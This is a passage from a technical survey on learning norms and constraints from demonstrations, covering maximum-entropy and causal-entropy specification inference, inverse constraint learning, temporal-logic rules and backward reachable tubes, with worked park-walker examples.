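The verdict changes when the random rate crosses about 58.6%, so the learner needs to know this rate precisely. An estimate from 100 simulated runs would have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too coarse to decide between the two norms. The rate also depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, adding a "stand still" action makes a walker who acts randomly less likely to step onto the grass, which lowers the score of the norm against walking there even though the demonstrations are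 the same.

### A norm and its negation

Awkwardly, the score is always the same for a norm and its negation, because the formula measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance but not in which direction. For example, two of the ten demonstrations satisfy "not A", compared with 70% of random runs, and $D(0.2\,\|\,0.7)$ is 0.534, the same as the score for A.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Any norm with $p < q$ then has probability zero, which eliminates "not A".

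Treating mistakes as random noise is reasonable for a careless demonstrator but not for one who is consistently mistaken. For example, a visitor may want to keep to the correct side of a path but have the local rule backwards. The visitor will be on the correct side less often than someone who picks a side at random, so the learner will reject the norm the visitor is trying to follow and may adopt its opposite.

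### Why the narrowest norm wins

Suppose that every run satisfying one norm also satisfies a second, wider norm, and that the same demonstrations satisfy both. The two norms have the same $p$, but the narrower one has a lower $q$. The derivative of the score with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

which is negative whenever the demonstrator does better than chance. A lower $q$ therefore means a higher score, and the narrowest norm wins.

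This preference is reasonable because, if the walker were following the wider norm and otherwise choosing routes at random, it would be unlikely for every route to satisfy the narrower one too. Suppose the walker goes round the lawn on ten mornings, always on the side with the pond, and that half of all routes round the lawn go that way. "Stay off the lawn and pass the pond" then makes the ten walks $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as "stay off the lawn" does. But people don't choose their routes at random. The walker may just like the pond, or may go that way out of habit.

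At its extreme, the preference would favour the norm "do exactly one of the things in the recordings". Only the list of candidates prevents this, because the method gives the same prior probability to every candidate on which the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Kasenberg and Scheutz penalised long formulas, which offers some protection against such additions.

The preference does make the search faster. Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a norm is quick, but calculating $q$ exactly can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. The algorithm starts with "always false" and works through progressively wider norms. It calculates $q$ for a norm only if more demonstrations satisfy it than satisfy any of the next narrower norms, since otherwise a narrower norm would score at least as well.

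### Five demonstrations from a teacher

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a grid of coloured tiles. The robot already had instructions to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the further rule that a robot must visit a drying tile before recharging if it has stepped in water. A small grammar of temporal formulas generated 930 candidates for this extra rule. The learner found the intended one in about 95 seconds, calculating $q$ for 172 candidates.

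The inferred rule also combined safely with the robot's existing rules, because joining two yes-or-no rules with "and" requires the robot to satisfy both. A reward from ordinary IRL was less dependable. It led an agent safely around the lava in one version of the grid, but through the lava in a version with one charging tile removed.

The task was easier because the demonstrator was a teacher. Someone who only wanted to reach the charger might have avoided the water. Those runs would satisfy the drying rule, but they would also satisfy the narrower rule "never step in water", which the grammar could express and which would have scored higher. The learner needed runs in which the demonstrator entered the water and then went to dry off. A teacher has a reason to provide such runs, but someone pursuing their own goals may never do so.

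### Separating choice from luck

The maximum-entropy model gives every failed run the same factor, no matter how hard the demonstrator tried. In SlimChance, where an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a failed attempt therefore counts against the norm as much as no attempt.

The model also raises the probability of every successful run, even if the success was pure luck, as if the agent could partly control chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can choose between a safe path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads to the same reward half the time and to a reward of −100 otherwise. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so a sensible agent would avoid it. But the maximum-entropy model treats the lucky outcome as available for a small fixed penalty of $\ln 2$, and if the agent discounts the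 future heavily enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, use causal entropy instead. This counts only the spread in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at each moment, and leaves out the spread in how the world responds. If $\xi$ is the history so far, the resulting policy is

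$$\pi(a \mid \xi) = e^{Q(\xi,a) - V(\xi)}, \qquad Q(\xi,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\xi a s')\big], \qquad V(\xi) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(\xi,a)}$$

At the end of the run, $V$ equals $\beta$ if the run satisfied the norm and 0 if it did not. The learner works backwards from there, averaging over the possible outcomes of each action, because the agent cannot control them, and taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the agent's possible actions. The result is a form of Boltzmann rationality, with $\beta$ again measuring how reliably the agent picks the better action. The version described earlier used $Q^*$, which assumed optimal behaviour from the next step onwards, while this version allows for errors at later steps too.

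The difference is large in SlimChance. If we treat each of the 30 steps as a separate run with the norm "be in the good state at the next step", trying has a $Q$ of $0.01\beta$ and not trying has a $Q$ of 0, so the model predicts an attempt with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.01\beta})$. With $\beta = 500$ this is 99.3%, and 30 attempts in a row are almost 900 million times as likely under the norm as under random behaviour, whether or not any attempt succeeds. With $\beta = 10$, they are only about 4 times as likely.

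The learner therefore needs a sensible value of $\beta$, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia usually choose the one that reproduces the observed success rate. In SlimChance, that would bring back the problem of luck. If all 30 attempts fail, as they usually would, only a policy that never tries matches the observed rate of zero, and that policy could not have produced the attempts. If one attempt succeeds, the observed rate is 3.3%, but no policy can achieve more than 1%. When success is this rare, the learner has to assume a value of $\beta$ rather than estimate it from outcomes.

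### Results with failed demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on a similar grid, where the agent slipped to the left with a probability of 1 in 32 at each step. The full task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if wet. They supplied six demonstrations. In one of them the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off, and nothing told the learner that this run had failed. (Labelled failures are a separate kind of evidence, which a later section covers.)

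| Candidate norm | Log-likelihood compared with random behaviour |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, and don't do so while wet | 15 |
| All three (the true task) | 27 |

The true task scored highest by 12 nats, a factor of about 160,000, despite the failed run. "Avoid lava" scored far below random behaviour, probably because an agent that only wanted to avoid lava would have no reason to head for a charger. The earlier score could not have shown this difference, because it never falls below zero for a norm that every demonstration satisfies.

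The comparison was still easy, because every candidate except random behaviour was part or all of the true task. The learner did not have to reject an incidental habit or an unrelated rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose the candidates and their prior probabilities, and they consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting.

They also scored a single failed run in which wind blew the agent off course while it was trying to reach a charger and avoid lava. With an assumed success rate of 90%, the causal model gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood of either half of the task or of random behaviour. In the older model, the true task ranked last and all three norms ranked below random behaviour, because a failure multiplies a norm's likelihood by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q$ is smallest. The true task has the smallest $q$ because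 it combines both requirements and is therefore the hardest to satisfy by chance.

The causal model needs more computation because the agent's choice can depend on the whole history. With four actions and two possible outcomes per step, ten steps produce about a billion histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a data structure called a binary decision diagram to merge histories that have the same consequences for the norm. The diagram for the true task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

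### Using surprise to propose norms

A likelihood ranks candidate norms, but another method has to generate them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) generates them from the steps that the current best guess fails to explain. It represents each norm as a finite automaton that accepts or rejects a run.

Suppose the robot slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then goes to the charger, and the current guess is "reach the charger and avoid lava". The detour is surprising because the robot could have gone straight to the charger. DISS calculates how much each point on the route contributes to the surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the demonstration's probability. It then picks a point and samples an alternative route from there, such as the direct one from the water to the charger. The current guess accepts that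 route, so DISS provisionally labels it a failure and searches for small automata that agree with all the labels so far. One of the smallest requires the robot to dry off between water and charger, which makes the detour unsurprising.

The labels are only guesses, so DISS sometimes keeps a worse candidate for a while and periodically returns to one of the best it has found. It scores candidates by adding their surprise to the length of their description, and the length term acts as a prior against complexity. This delays incidental habits from entering the norm but doesn't keep them out, because the description of a habit is counted only once, while each repetition adds evidence for it. If describing "pass the pond" adds 10 nats, the walker's habit becomes part of the norm after 15 mornings.

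DISS learned the drying rule in two experiments. In the first, it started with two complete demonstrations and none of the rules. In the second, it started with one incomplete demonstration and the rules about the charger and the lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations in the second experiment, and it beat both a search in order of size and a version of itself that chose points on the route at random. The learned automata still differed from the true one in cases that the grid and the time limit made almost impossible to tell apart. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, since no demonstration in a grid without lava can teach a robot to avoid lava.

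DISS did less well in a later test. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, combined it with a language model that read a description of the task and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable. Without these answers, DISS failed to find an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the iterations allowed. With them, it often succeeded, and many runs found exactly the true automaton. The demonstrations still mattered, because even when the description included all the rules, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton. But in that condition, much of the norm came from the text rather than the behaviour.

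### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Shehab and colleagues' 2025 reward-machine algorithm also assumes a demonstrator that maximises reward plus entropy, but uses the randomness as information. Such a demonstrator takes every action with some probability, so its exact probabilities reveal how it values every option. The algorithm compares these probabilities after different histories to infer how the reward machine's internal state depends on history, and is guaranteed to find an equivalent machine if the histories are long enough. For a 16-state grid and a machine with up to four internal states, the guarantee requires histories of 256 steps, although six were enough in the patrol experiment.

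A finite sample makes this harder. Two sets of observed frequencies almost always differ a little by chance, so a learner that treated every difference as real would infer memory that the demonstrator does not have. Shehab and colleagues (2026) use data more efficiently by asking for extensions of particular trajectories, but their method still relies on exact probabilities.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared rules inferred from how people arranged objects with rules the same people stated directly. The researchers had built some initial arrangements from twelve formulas. Six of these formulas appeared in the rules inferred from every participant's demonstrations, and the other six in 74% to 91% of cases, which was more often than in the participants' formal or written descriptions. The researchers conclude that demonstrations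 are more reliable than direct specification. However, this measure counts how many intended formulas appear and doesn't penalise extra ones, so a method that turned every habit into a rule could also do well.

### Errors that cluster in hard situations

Each model defines random noise differently. In the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator has the same chance of success in every run, regardless of earlier runs. Its successful runs are distributed like random successful runs, and the same holds for its failed runs. In the causal model, errors happen at individual steps and are exponentially rarer the worse they are. The demonstrator knows the norm and the world's true probabilities, and the same $\beta$ applies everywhere.

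Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy term lets a learner treat poor choices as random mistakes, which matters because people often choose suboptimally in complex tasks. But people make more mistakes in some situations than in others, and neither model allows for this. The calculations below use invented figures to show the effect of this omission.

Suppose the walker tries never to cross the lawn but is late on four mornings out of ten and crosses on all four. A random walker would stay off the lawn half the time. The norm "never walk on the lawn" has a success rate of 60% and scores 0.20 nats in total. The alternative "never walk on the lawn unless you are late" has a success rate of 100%, against a random rate of 70%, and scores 3.57. The learner therefore assigns the version with the exception about 29 times the probability of the version without it. If the same four lapses had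 been split evenly between late and ordinary mornings, the scores would have been nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.26.

Another problem with the causal model is that it predicts the fewest errors where an error most reduces the chance of keeping the norm. Suppose a path has two forks, one well lit and one dark, and each is the last choice that matters in its run. A wrong turn lowers the chance of keeping the norm by 30 percentage points at the lit fork and by 90 at the dark one. The demonstrator chooses correctly on all ten visits to the lit fork but on only eight of ten visits to the dark one.

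With $\beta = 10$, the model predicts one error in about 8,000 visits to the dark fork. The demonstrator made two in ten, so the demonstrations are about 100 times less likely under the true norm than under random behaviour. The best single value is $\beta \approx 2.5$, which makes them about 90 times more likely under the true norm than under random behaviour. But the model then predicts errors on 32% of visits to the lit fork, where there were none, and on 9% of visits to the dark fork, where the actual rate was 20%. A norm that covers only the lit fork, with its own best value of $\beta$, makes the demonstrations about 11 times more likely than the true norm does, even though the demonstrator usually turned the right way in the dark too.

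One remedy is to estimate a separate success rate for each kind of situation, which removes the penalty for clustered lapses in the park example. If the learner assumes that the walker does no better than chance when late, the norm without the exception scores 4.16 nats, all from the six ordinary mornings. The norm with the exception scores the same. More mornings of the same kind would raise both scores equally, so the learner still could not tell whether the walker accepts lateness as an excuse or merely gives in to it. This tie is one case of a general impossibility result, which the section on biases explains.

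## Inferring prohibitions from what the demonstrator did not do

The scores in the last two sections compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. If the learner already knows the demonstrator's goal, it can make a more informative comparison with an agent that pursues the same goal but has no norm to obey. If the demonstrator keeps passing up an opportunity that this agent would take, that is evidence of a prohibition. Researchers call this constraint inference or inverse constraint learning. A constraint is a set of states or actions that the demonstrator must avoid, however much reward they would bring.

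Suppose a random walker would stay off the lawn half the time. Five walks round it are $2^5$, or 32, times as likely under a strictly obeyed norm as under random behaviour. If the learner knows that the walker wants to get home in the fewest steps and is good at doing so, the same five walks favour the norm by about 530 million to 1. Most of that increase comes from knowing that the walker is good at finding short routes.

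### Removing the alternatives

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with an MDP that has a known reward $R$ but lacks the constraint. They apply Boltzmann rationality to whole trajectories, in a world where every action has a definite result. If $C$ is the constraint, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \xi \text{ never enters } C \\ 0 & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

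where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. Adding a constraint takes trajectories out of this sum but leaves the rewards of the others alone, so every remaining trajectory becomes more likely by the same factor. Let $m$ be the probability that a demonstrator without the constraint would have entered $C$. For a set $D$ of $N$ demonstrations that all avoid $C$,

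$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{N}$$

If even one demonstration enters $C$, the ratio is zero, so the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

In the park, crossing the lawn takes 8 steps and walking round it takes 12. With $\beta = 1$, a walker without a norm against crossing would cross 98.2% of the time. Each walk round the lawn therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 55.6, and five walks multiply them by about 530 million.

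Demonstrations give almost no evidence of a prohibition on something the demonstrator had no reason to do. If crossing took 12 steps and going round took 8, the same five walks would favour the norm by only 1.1 to 1. Violation cost had a similar problem with things that a random agent rarely does.

### The greedy search

Without restrictions, this comparison would favour the narrowest norm, just as the maximum-entropy score did. That norm forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only minimal constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. Forbidding a feature such as "grass" rules out every state that has it.

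Their algorithm finds the minimal constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. It adds this constraint to the model, recalculates the demonstrator's expected behavior, and looks for the next one. Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. But after two rounds, this greedy search is guaranteed to have removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of constraints, and the guarantee never drops below about 63%, however many rounds it runs.

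The search also needs a stopping rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the method with an explicit penalty on the number of constraints. The original algorithm stops when the next constraint would bring the predicted trajectories closer to the observed ones by less than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 nats. A constraint improves the match by $-\ln(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of journeys on which a demonstrator without that constraint would have broken it. At this threshold, the algorithm accepts a prohibition only if $m$ is more than about 9.5%.

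They tested the method on a 9×9 grid in which an agent moved from one bottom corner to the other, with a reward for short paths. The true world contained forbidden states, a forbidden feature and forbidden actions. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three kinds, and the ones it chose matched the true ones. But it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

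Scobee and Sastry's other test used 16 volunteers, who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned a reward, rather than assuming one, by applying IRL to walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm then correctly placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle, along with three spurious ones elsewhere. It did not mark every square of the obstacle because, once it had blocked the middle, the model predicted that people would rarely step on the rest.

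A learner can therefore reproduce the behaviour with a list of blocked squares without learning the rule. If the park model has no feature for grass, the learner may forbid only a few squares in the middle of the lawn. If the model has that feature, "no grass" rules out every path across the lawn at once, so the learner chooses it over any single square.

More demonstrations make false constraints less likely. If one journey in ten passes through a permitted square, there is a 35% chance that none of ten demonstrations will, but only about a 0.003% chance that none of a hundred will. In the grid experiment, runs with fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold produced many false constraints.

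If the demonstrator is careless, though, more data also rules out true constraints, because slips accumulate as they did under the action-based score. After the walker crosses the lawn once, the algorithm can no longer infer "no grass" and can forbid only the squares of lawn the walker did not step on. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

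### How much the evidence owes to competence

The obvious way to relax this assumption is to let the walker break the norm occasionally. The table uses the two-route model above to compare a norm that forbids walking on the grass with no norm at all, under different assumptions about the walker. The slip rate is the probability that a walker who accepts the norm crosses the grass anyway.

| Demonstrations | Slip rate | Odds for the norm if β = 1 | If β = 0.1 | If β = 0 |
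|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five walks round | 0 | 530 million to 1 | 96 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Five walks round | 5% | 410 million to 1 | 74 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| Five walks round, one across | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five walks round, one across | 5% | 21 million to 1 | 6 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Across the top row, the odds fall from 530 million to 32 even though the demonstrations stay the same. A detour is strong evidence of a norm only if the walker would otherwise have taken the short cut. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a walker without any norm takes the detour 40% of the time anyway. When $\beta$ is 0, the known reward contributes nothing, and the odds match those of the random baseline.

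In the bottom row, the single crossing lowers the odds in favor of the norm by a factor of about 12 at $\beta = 0.1$. Odds of 6 to 1 are not strong evidence either. If only one lawn in ten has such a norm, they raise the probability that this lawn has one to about 41%.

The learner cannot safely estimate $\beta$ from the same walks. Someone who always goes round looks equally like a competent walker with a norm and an incompetent walker without one, and the value of $\beta$ that best fits the second description is zero. Scobee and Sastry's experiment with the empty floor suggests a better source, which is the same people walking where the norm does not apply. Suppose the walker also crosses a paved square with the same two distances. If the walker cuts across it on 49 mornings out of 50, $\beta$ is about 1, compared with about 0.1 for 30 mornings out of 50.

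The odds also depend on the assumed reward. Suppose the walker has no norm but dislikes wet grass as much as five extra steps. Crossing is then as bad as walking 13 steps, and with $\beta = 1$ the walker goes round 73% of the time. A learner that knew about the dislike would put the odds of the norm at 5 to 1 after five walks. A learner that assumed the walker cared only about distance would still put them at 530 million to 1. A false belief about the distances, the kind of error the next section covers, would mislead the learner in the same way.

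### From forbidden squares to readable rules

A long list of forbidden state–action pairs is hard to check and does not transfer to new environments. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, add a step that turns the list into rules. Their example is a driver who learns not to leave the road. Without the concept "road", a learner has to forbid each off-road position separately, and those prohibitions would not apply in another town.

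Their method runs in a loop. The learner calculates the best policy for the known reward and the constraints found so far, and compares it with the observed trajectories to infer a new constraint, much as Scobee and Sastry do. It then passes the constraints and the trajectories to ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules consistent with examples. ILASP treats the constraints as examples of what the rules should forbid and the trajectories as examples of what they should allow. The user supplies background knowledge and a vocabulary. The learner then translates the rules back into forbidden actions in the MDP. These usually cover more situations than the original constraint, so one rule can replace many constraints and the loop needs fewer rounds.

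They tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on simulated traffic, where the norms concerned traffic lights and giving way to cars from the right. It produced a compact set of rules in both settings. They gave these rules to a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error, to speed up its training and keep it from breaking norms while it trained. They also transferred the rules to a combined traffic environment. A learner that strictly obeys the rules can still break norms if the rules are wrong.

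Generalising from bad evidence can make an error more harmful. If Scobee and Sastry's algorithm wrongly forbids one square, the harm is limited, but a rule induced from that square may forbid a whole class of places that no demonstrator ever visited. Similarly, if the learner mistakes a violation for permitted behaviour, the rule it induces may permit a whole class of violations. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, recognises that recordings of real people will include some who follow too closely or speed up when the light turns orange. He proposes that people read the rules and reject bad ones. They could catch "accelerate on orange", but they are less likely to catch a sensible-sounding prohibition that nobody holds, such as a rule against using a side road that drivers merely find slow.

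### Temporal rules from inefficient demonstrators

The prohibitions so far apply all the time, but a robot at a crossing must wait only until the light turns green. *ILCL* (2025) uses this example and learns constraints written in temporal logic. Its method outperformed existing ones on four tasks with such constraints, and a real robot could use the learned constraints to fit a peg into a shallow hole.

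Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, had already learned LTL formulas by assuming that each demonstration satisfies the unknown formula and approximately minimises an objective such as path length. Most methods for learning LTL formulas also need examples of violations, which would mean asking someone to spill a drink or crash a robot, for example. Chou and colleagues don't need these examples because a trajectory that the demonstrator did not take, despite its lower value of that objective, can serve the same purpose. A longer version, *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2021), adds proofs and an experiment on a physical robot.

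The learner has to find the structure of the formula and also where its propositions are true. In the park, it would not know in advance which area counts as the lawn, only that the area has a certain kind of shape, such as a box. To find the boundary, Chou and colleagues use local optimality. A trajectory is locally optimal if no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this as equations. For a single unknown constraint $g(x_t,\theta) \le 0$ that must hold at every step, where $\theta$ describes the boundary, the most important are

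$$\nabla_{x_t} c(\xi) + \lambda_t \nabla_{x_t} g(x_t,\theta) + \dots = 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, g(x_t,\theta) = 0, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0$$

The dots stand for constraints that the learner already knows, including the laws of motion. The number $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the unknown constraint restricts the trajectory at step $t$, and it can be positive only where the trajectory touches the constraint's boundary.

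Like a string pulled tight, an efficient path round a lawn is straight except where it bends round a corner. Moving inwards at a bend would shorten the path, so something must forbid it, and the boundary must pass through the bend. The learner looks for a $\theta$ that explains every bend in the demonstrations.

Real paths are not perfectly optimal, so no $\theta$ satisfies the equations exactly. Chou and colleagues therefore have the learner minimise the total amount by which the demonstrations violate the equations, while still requiring every demonstration to obey the constraint. The method can handle a walker who wastes steps, but not one who cuts a corner of the grass.

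Wasted steps can still affect the inferred boundary. If the walker keeps a metre away from the lawn, the most likely forbidden area includes a metre of permitted ground beside the grass. A demonstration that passes closer corrects this, because the forbidden area cannot contain any point that a demonstrator used. Going round the longer side of the lawn does not cause this error, because that path, though a poor choice overall, is locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment improves it.

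Chou and colleagues show that local optimality is enough to locate regions when the formula's structure is known, but that learning the structure requires some degree of optimality in the high-level plan. Suppose a courier has parcels for a library and a bakery. The whole trip takes 20 minutes with the library first and 26 with the bakery first, and the courier goes to the bakery first. Both paths are locally optimal. The choice of the slower order is evidence of a rule against visiting the library before the bakery (¬library U bakery) only if the courier would otherwise choose the faster one.

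The method finds the structure by searching for counterexamples. The learner proposes a formula that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a more efficient trajectory that also satisfies it. For the candidate "visit both", the 20-minute trip is a counterexample. A courier who only had to visit both places would have preferred that trip, so the learner rejects the candidate and proposes another. "Visit both, and not the library before the bakery" rules out the 20-minute trip, and the learner finds no other counterexample. Under mild assumptions, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations.

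If the courier may be inefficient, a slightly faster alternative no longer refutes anything, so the learner has to decide how much waste to allow. Here the demonstrated trip takes 30% longer than the alternative. A learner that allows 20% infers the rule about order, while one that allows 40% accepts "visit both" because it is the shorter rule. The allowance plays the same role as $\beta$ did for the walker, except that it is a hard threshold. A detour just within the allowance is not evidence of a rule, even if the courier repeats it a hundred times.

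Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a simulated quadrotor, and it outperformed other methods that learn LTL formulas from successful examples only. A real arm then learned a tabletop task with several stages. These systems have continuous, high-dimensional states, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's method took hours on a world with 77 states. But the method assumes that every demonstration succeeded. If someone includes a run that broke the formula by accident, the learner must weaken the formula or redraw a region until that run complies.

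### Forbidden states and states of no return

Even perfect demonstrators can mislead a learner about what is forbidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, which contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, from its backward reachable tube, which also includes the states in which failure can no longer be prevented.

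Suppose a cyclist rides towards a lawn at 6 metres per second, on a bicycle that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 9 metres to stop. At that speed, a position 8 metres from the lawn is not on the grass, but the bicycle will end up there whatever the cyclist does. (Assume there is no room to turn.)

A cyclist who must stay off the grass therefore also avoids being 8 metres away at that speed. Qadri and colleagues prove that the same policies are best for avoiding the failure set and for avoiding the whole tube. A policy that never fails cannot enter the tube, since failure would then be certain, and a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. The learner therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations alone whether the demonstrator had the failure set or the whole tube in mind.

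They then show which one a learner will actually find. In one common approach, the learner compares the states that the demonstrator visits with those that an unconstrained agent would visit. The ideal score for a state is

$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{dem}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits it. The score is infinite where the unconstrained agent goes and the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator behaves with enough randomness to visit every safe state sooner or later, these are exactly the states in the tube.

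That condition is hard to meet, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves many safe states unvisited. Demonstrators with different goals visit more of them, which is one reason to combine several tasks. In Qadri and colleagues' experiment, a simulated car steered round a circular obstacle for about 200 combinations of start and goal, despite disturbances that pushed it off course. One version of the car could turn and change speed quickly, and the other had less than half its control range. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, which the researchers computed separately. The less responsive car's constraint was visibly larger, though its demonstrators had avoided the same obstacle. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to safe states that the demonstrations did not cover.

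This matters when the learner is not built like the demonstrator. A second bicycle with brakes twice as strong needs only 4.5 metres to stop from the same speed. If it follows the constraint learned from the first, it will never be 7 metres from the lawn at 6 metres per second, although it could stop easily. The norm was about grass, but the learned constraint also reflects the limits of the first bicycle's brakes.

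Transfer in the other direction is less of a problem. Qadri and colleagues expect a sluggish system to become too cautious as well if it uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. If the bicycle with weak brakes can stay off the grass from its current position, it can also do so from every point it passes on the way. The bicycle with strong brakes could stay off the grass from those points too, so none of them lies in the tube learned from it. The learned constraint therefore doesn't forbid anything that the bicycle with weak brakes could safely do. However, that bicycle must plan ahead with its own brakes in mind. If it only checks whether its current state is forbidden, it will start braking at 4.5 metres, which is too late to stay off the grass.

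Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With the two bicycles, that would reduce the forbidden distance from 9 metres to 4.5, and adding a pedestrian would bring the boundary almost to the edge of the grass. They also raise the possibility of learning constraints over features that do not depend on how the system moves. "On grass" is such a feature, so a formula like G ¬onLawn can transfer between bicycles more easily than a region of positions and speeds, provided someone has given the learner the proposition.

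### Constraints without unsafe data

Many methods for learning constraints need either an exact model of how the world responds or practice runs in which the learner may break the rules it is trying to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids both. Its learner first fits a model of the world to the demonstrations. It then randomly varies the actions in short stretches of a demonstration and uses the model to predict what would have happened. It keeps the variations that would have earned more than the demonstrator did and treats them as probable violations. It combines this evidence with KKT conditions like those above to train a neural network that scores how unsafe each state is.

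A proof by contradiction explains why the variations are kept. Suppose a variation did not break the constraint and, together with the best permitted continuation after it, earned more reward than the demonstrator's trajectory. The two would then form a better permitted trajectory, which is impossible if the demonstrator was globally optimal. The variation must therefore have broken the constraint.

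If the demonstrator was merely careless, the proof fails and the method can infer prohibitions that don't exist. Suppose the walker dawdles one morning and takes 14 steps round the lawn. The usual 12-step route earns more reward, so it would count as a probable violation, although it never touches the grass. Other demonstrations that use the 12-step route would be evidence against this. Zhang and colleagues say they don't expect the conditions of the proof to hold exactly and treat the comparison as a soft criterion.

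They tested it in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles and measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions as a share of their combined area. The average was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data. Each method's predicted region was set to the 15% of positions with the highest scores, so the test compared where the methods placed the region but not their estimates of its size.

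In five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints violated the true constraints 34.6% to 96.8% less often than policies trained with ICSDICE's. In one task, violations fell from 82 to 15 per thousand steps. The new method learned its constraints from the 50,000 expert steps alone, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 recorded steps of suboptimal behaviour, some of it possibly unsafe.

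In another of their experiments, the learner knew that the constraint was a wall across the robot's track and had to find the wall's position from one demonstration. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it estimated −2.98, and the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot with a wall in the same place, it estimated −2.05, which forbids almost a metre of open track. Zhang and colleagues connect the larger error with the demonstration, which missed the KKT conditions by more. A learner watching the walker who keeps a metre away from the lawn would probably make the same kind of error.

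Some researchers do not try to recover the constraint and instead train the learner only to behave safely. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise methods that judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps are safe. A run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, then scores only 37%, so the learner may become far too cautious. Conversely, a large enough reward can make it accept steps that are only 50% likely to be safe. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, evaluates each action separately. It tries to keep the value of actions in unfamiliar states below that of actions in the nearest demonstrated state, and rewards actions that lead back to familiar states.

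A robot that has strayed can thus learn to recover, which it could not do with Scheutz and Little's method. But SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe whether the demonstrator gave something up by avoiding them or simply had no reason to go there. It also produces no rule that a person could read and dispute. If the walker took the detour because of a mistake about distances, nobody could tell from the resulting policy.

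## Biases, false beliefs and poor planning

An office worker leaves every evening by the main exit, 12 steps from her desk. A side door is only 9 steps away, and anyone may use it. It is unlocked, but she believes it is locked and has never tried the handle. To a learner that knows the door is unlocked, she appears to want to get home but to keep ignoring the quicker way out.

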